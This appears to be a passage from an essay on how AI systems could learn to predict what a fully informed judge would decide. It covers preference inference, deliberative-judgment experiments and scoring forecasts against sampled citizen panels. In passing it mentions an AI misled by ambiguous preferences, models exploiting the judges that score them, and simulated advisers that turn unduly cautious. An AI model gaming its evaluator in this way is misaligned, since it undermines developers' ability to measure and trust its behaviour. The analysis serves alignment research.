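Nobody can ask a fully informed judge for her verdicts, the way they could ask Ben what he would think if payment were certain to work. A model that predicts her verdicts therefore has to learn about her from other people's behaviour, opinions or writing. What it learns depends on which of these its developers use and what they score its predictions against.

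### Why real verdicts improve forecasts

Suppose a model forecasts whether a town's planning committee will approve each application. Let p be how often the committee approves applications of a certain kind, and q the probability that the model gives. A common way to score such a forecast is by its squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the committee approves and q² if it refuses. On average this comes to

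$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term comes from the committee's own variation, and no forecast can reduce it. The first is zero when q equals p. If the committee approves 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% has an average error of 0.21, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both have 0.25. Training adjusts the model to lower the error, so with enough verdicts its forecast moves towards 70%. Developers usually train language models with a different penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, but its average is also lowest when the forecast matches the true frequency.

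A developer can't compute a model's error in predicting a fully informed judge's verdicts, because those verdicts are never observed. If one model gives a 90% chance that she would approve of the religious school's closure and another gives 20%, no observation will ever lower either forecast's score. The developer can still catch some mistakes, such as a model giving approval and disapproval an 80% chance each, or predicting that she would recommend drinking bleach. But many models could pass such tests and still give different probabilities that she would approve of the closure.

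### Three curves through the same points

A developer might hope to get around this by measuring how opinions change as people learn more, then extending the trend. Suppose that 40% of people approve of some act before studying it, 50% after one hour of study and 55% after two. These figures are imaginary, and so are the three curves below, which give the percentage who approve after t hours:

$$f_1(t)=60-20\cdot 2^{-t},\qquad f_2(t)=f_1(t)+35\,h(t),\qquad f_3(t)=f_1(t)-40\,h(t),$$

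$$\text{where}\quad h(t)=\frac{t(t-1)(t-2)}{(t+10)^3}.$$

Since h is zero at 0, 1 and 2 hours, all three curves fit the data exactly. As t grows, h approaches 1 and the curves separate.

| Hours of study | First curve | Second curve | Third curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 63.1% | 56.4% |
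| 100 | 60.0% | 85.5% | 30.8% |
| Limit | 60% | 95% | 20% |

The third curve could describe people who find the usual arguments for the act persuasive on the first afternoon but discover their flaws over the following months. Another survey after three hours wouldn't reveal this. Even after ten hours, the gaps between the curves are about as large as the margin of error in a survey of a thousand people.

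Most of us would choose the first curve because it is the simplest. That is sensible, but it is a guess about how people learn, and it would have been wrong about Ben, who kept opposing payment until the evidence that it worked was nearly conclusive. When a trained model extends a trend, the curve it follows depends on its design and on the other data its developers used, both of which may be unrelated to the judge.

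### Values and errors in the same behaviour

One could instead try to work out what people value from what they do, and then calculate what they would want if they made no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't support this calculation. They call what a person values a reward function, R, and the process that turns those values into actions a planner, p. The planner contains all the person's good reasoning and all their mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which

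$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Suppose Tom says every evening that he will watch one episode of a series, and then watches four. Different combinations of values and self-control explain this equally well. The usual explanation is that he values his sleep and has little self-control late at night.

| What Tom values | How he acts on it | What he would do without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Badly, late at night | Stop after one episode |
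| Doing exactly what he does | Perfectly | Watch four |
| Doing the opposite of what he does | By always choosing the worst option | Anything except watch four |
| Nothing | From habit | Nothing in particular |

All four explanations predict Tom's evenings perfectly, but they imply different things about what an error-free Tom would want. Any reward function fits his behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching Tom for longer doesn't help. Asking him doesn't settle it either, because his answers are more behaviour, and someone has to decide whether to believe them.

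Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that predicts Tom's behaviour can produce the last three explanations with a few extra lines. A program for the sensible explanation can also produce its reverse, by putting a minus sign in front of the values and having the planner remove it. So we can't use simplicity to tell what Tom wants from its opposite.

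They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of their errors would have to include that difference. This step is a conjecture, and the weakest in the argument. The shortest description of how Tom's brain produces his behaviour might already contain his values and his lapses as separate parts, and then the sensible explanation would need no extra length. Physicists do find laws of nature, even though a similar argument would seem to show that they can't, since one could always write the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions and add a law that does nothing.

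This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the minus sign. We could rule out the reversed explanation by assuming that people mostly get what they want, which is reasonable but also favours the second explanation, on which Tom never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and they think people must share some of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Later work makes the assumptions explicit. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023), for instance, presents a framework in which researchers must state some normative specifications before they infer how someone makes decisions.

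Knowing the person's bias may not be enough. Suppose a woman goes running on half of all mornings, and we know that she gives later benefits and harms a third of the weight of immediate ones. Running might be unpleasant now (−2) and good for her later (+6), or pleasant now (+2) and bad for her knees later (−6). Either way the weighted total is zero, which would explain why she goes half the time. For a less impatient version of her, who gave the future 90% of the weight of the present, the totals would be 3.4 and −3.4, so she would run nearly every morning in the first case and hardly ever in the second. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that this kind of ambiguity can arise for several kinds of biased discounting. The result is less sweeping than Armstrong and Mindermann's because it depends on the situations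 in which we observe her, and we might learn more from her choices in other situations.

Missing information causes a similar problem. If someone can't tell two options apart, their choices reveal only how good they expect an option that looks like that to be. We could raise the value of one option and lower the value of the other so that this expectation stayed the same, and the person would choose exactly as before. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which some of the values that fit a person's choices would lead an AI to pick a worse option. It also describes simple settings where people see only part of the situation but their choices still reveal their values, apart from a constant added to all of them that doesn't affect any choice.

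People also choose things as means to something else. If a model learns that people like having money and treats money as an end, it may pile up money and never spend it. A fully informed judge would know which things people want as means and which as ends, but choices alone often don't show this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple constructed example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can make the standard method of learning rewards go badly wrong.

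### Asking a language model for her opinion

Developers can tell a language model to say what a fully informed judge would say, but neither stage of its training includes a verdict from such a judge. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text. When it is then told to answer as the judge would, the likely next words are the ones that tend to follow descriptions of wise and knowledgeable people, so the model draws on how novelists, philosophers and advice columnists write about them. In the second stage, developers train the model on ratings, which favour answers that raters liked.

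The instruction may still improve an answer by making the model rely more on well-informed people, who have written a great deal about bleach, and less on careless ones. It should help most where informed people have already reached a view and written it down. On a question that would take another century of inquiry to settle, the model can only imitate the style of someone who has finished that inquiry.

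The closest tests change a model's role or the form of the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of asking models about dilemmas told by a narrator. When the instructions asked for a verdict first, models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases. When the instructions didn't ask for a judgment and another model sorted the free-form replies into the same categories, that figure fell to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict. The paper suggests that asking for a verdict brings out the "moral judge". The sorting may explain some of the drop, since tactful advice can imply blame without stating it. But the dilemmas were the same, so for any particular judge, at least one of these ways of asking must give a poor forecast.

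Assigning a model a role can have effects that are hard to predict. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o blamed narrators more when it was given a persona than when it wasn't, while the scores of two other models moved in the opposite direction. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), model agents played advisers in a study of whether deaths in a crisis make people more likely to suspect a hostile act. The agents treated the phrase "without further information" as an instruction not to jump to conclusions, and they all ended up cautious. Such caution suits a sensible adviser, but the study was about how people react. Prompting a model to act as a fully informed judge could produce the same caution, and we would have no verdict of hers to check it against.

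### What four experiments really predicted

A model's accuracy can be measured only against answers that somebody supplies. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. They object that there may be no single correct answer where reasonable people can disagree. A high score on such a test is still informative, as long as we remember whose answers the model matched.

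One experiment closely resembles the example of the three curves, because it recorded what the same people thought after different amounts of time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, participants gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and then another 180, and they couldn't look anything up. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and they could search the web.

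The purpose was to save money. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that a careful judgment might take five hours, so a developer would pay for five hours of work to get one training label. Quick judgments cost less and often point in the same direction as careful ones, so Evans and colleagues trained models on both. They scored the models on how well they predicted each person's final answer to questions held back from that person's training data.

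| Method | Error on quantities | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method, with all slow judgments in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best method, with about 97% of them removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The third row is encouraging, since the models did almost as well when most of the slow judgments were missing. The last row shows that the target was people's final judgments rather than the truth. A model that always gave the correct answer did much worse than one that always predicted 50%, because people were often unsure or mistaken even at the end. To score well, a model's predictions had to be about as uncertain as the judgments of someone who had spent four minutes on a question about whales or eight on one about a senator.

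Evans and colleagues call their data unsuitable. The slow judgments differed less from the fast ones than they had hoped. They couldn't distinguish real differences between participants from noise, and with fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the algorithms couldn't learn much from the questions themselves. One of the best methods ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person and used other people's answers to the same question, so it can't help with a question nobody has answered. They recommend tasks that reward longer thought, and answers that contain more information than a single probability.

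*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tried using conversation to get people to reflect. In the first study, 21 participants watched a computer character gather apples near other characters' orchards and judged whether it behaved respectfully. In the second, nine others judged what a self-driving car should do when it was bound to harm someone. Each participant first discussed examples with a language model, which suggested features they might be relying on and asked about others. The conversations averaged about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. The participants then labelled 50 scenarios, and GPT-3.5, with the conversation as context, predicted their labels for scenarios it hadn't seen.

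The reflective conversation made predictions more accurate. The method that used it was right 68% of the time in the first study and 65% in the second, compared with 59% and 53% for a similar method without it. These figures correct for one label being more common. But in the second study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels reached 79%, which suggests that ordinary examples can help more than a discussion of them.

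The target was each participant's own opinion shortly after the conversation. Several participants changed their idea of respect because of the language model's suggestions. This may be what reflection should do, but the system therefore helped to produce the opinions it then had to predict. Different suggestions might have led the same person to different labels, and the study provides no way to determine which labels were better.

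Experts can spend longer on a question and know more about it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, assembled 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. They think it is easier to agree on whether an objection works than on whether, say, utilitarianism is true. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict those ratings. The model improved on held-out critiques in all five splits of the data, and closed about half the gap to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8.

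Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained model gave scores of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the very weak critiques written by language models, while the trained model gave none of them a score that high. The improvement remained after the researchers had the critiques reworded, which is good evidence that the model learned something about their content and not only to penalize a fluent style. The researchers still expect that a model trained to get high scores from this judge would find ways to exploit it.

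The model mostly learned to predict the opinion of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The other raters covered far fewer. Her ratings are probably better than a crowd's, but if she tends to undervalue some kind of objection, a model that matched her perfectly would undervalue it too.

In the fourth experiment, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had models label moral claims by coherence alone, without human verdicts. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises others, favouring sets in which each label is easy to predict from the rest and none contradict one another. With this method, four open models agreed with at least 81% of the labels in a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowd workers' everyday moral judgments. Training on the models' own labels worked about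 as well as training on human ones.

This is impressive and suggests that models pick up a good deal of ordinary morality from text, but the score measures agreement with crowd workers. The other main test set, ETHICS, came largely from workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and it excludes ambiguous cases, where people most need a judge. Coherence can't fully explain the result either, since many moral outlooks are coherent. The method works when the base model already represents the relevant concept strongly, and a model trained on human writing represents common human opinion very strongly. If a fully informed judge would reject some common opinion, we have no reason to expect this method to reveal that.

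### A real panel and a random sample

In each of these experiments the researchers could measure success because real people gave answers. A developer can do the same for harder questions by replacing the fully informed judge with a panel that actually meets. For example, twelve people chosen by lot might study a case for five hours, question experts who disagree, discuss it and vote in private. The prediction target is how such a panel would vote. Most cases would never reach a panel, but the developer would run one on a random sample:

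1. The model records a forecast for every case.
2. The developer then selects some cases at random.
3. Panels decide those cases without seeing the forecasts.
4. The developer compares the votes with the forecasts, and keeps the cases used for this test separate from any used for training.

Because the cases are chosen at random, the average error in the sample is a fair estimate of the average error in all cases, including those no panel hears. Suppose a model answers 10,000 difficult questions in a month, panels decide 200 of them, and the model predicted the wrong verdict in 20. Its error rate is about 10%, give or take four percentage points. The panels would need 12,000 person-hours, compared with 600,000 to decide all 10,000 cases. If the developer instead chose cases that users had complained about, the result would be weak evidence about the rest.

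Running two separate panels on some cases would show how accurate any model could be. If a fraction p of all possible panels would approve of an act, two of them will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the lowest average squared error a forecast can have is half that, p(1 − p). So if pairs of panels disagree about 20% of cases, no model can get its average squared error below 0.10. The disagreement is also worth predicting. Goyal and colleagues found that deliberation increased disagreement on some questions, and a model that predicts only the majority's view would not show this.

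Cooper and colleagues ran a small panel of roughly this kind to check their ratings. Four people separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On a scale where 0 means identical, their first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their last ones by 0.058 to 0.069. They settled all but three of their large disagreements. One they settled was about a critique whose conclusion some of them accepted and others rejected. One they didn't settle resulted from different views of how intuitive a thought experiment was. Six people who work on similar questions may agree more easily than twelve chosen at random, but the exercise shows that a panel can record what it failed to settle.

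A panel also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. How people vote after five hours of study is a fact about their behaviour, and a model can predict it without separating their values from their errors. But the developer has to ask the panel what it wants Dana to do given what she knows, and include "compare the readings with the logs first" among the options. Few current tests would detect a model that never advised checking first. Only 3 of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey examine whether models can recognise when they need more information.

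Simulating the panel with language models would be cheaper, but it doesn't work yet. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built agents from the survey answers of 498 people in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. In a separate test with agents based on invented citizens, 35 to 50% changed sides during three rounds of debate. With five of the six models, persuasion doesn't seem to explain where the groups ended up, because they ended up in almost the same place when no agent could see what the others had written. Jang and colleagues suggest using such agents to bring out arguments instead. A developer could put those arguments in a real panel's briefing papers.

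Some researchers already treat deliberative polls as a standard for AI. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses them to assess how language models influence their users' views, on the grounds that many people regard the polls' influence on participants as beneficial. But participants choose among options that someone else has written, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. If the best answer isn't on the list, the panel can't vote for it, and a model that predicts the panel perfectly won't suggest it.

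The larger loss is that the panel still makes the errors its members share, which predicting a fully informed judge was meant to avoid. Five hours of study should reduce these errors, but a panel in 1800 might have studied slavery for five hours and still approved of it. A model that predicted that panel perfectly would have given terrible advice, and nothing in the sample would have revealed the problem. The score also wouldn't reward the model for becoming wiser than the panel. If the model found an argument that would change everyone's mind after a year of study, giving the argument's conclusion would count as an error.

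Random samples are also likely to miss rare catastrophic answers. If one question in 10,000 leads the model to such an answer, a sample of 200 will miss it about 98% of the time. The developer can sample dangerous-looking cases more often, as long as each gets less weight in the average, but this helps only with dangers somebody has thought of.

A developer can learn a little about the remaining errors by sending a few of the sampled cases to a second panel that studies them for a month. If the second panel reverses 2% of the five-hour verdicts, the five-hour verdicts are probably good enough for most purposes. If it reverses 30%, the model should express much less confidence, and the developer should find out which kinds of question account for the reversals. Even a month is far from full information, and on the third imaginary curve most of the change comes after ten hours. But the month-long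 panel's verdicts can be observed, so a forecast of them can be shown to be wrong.
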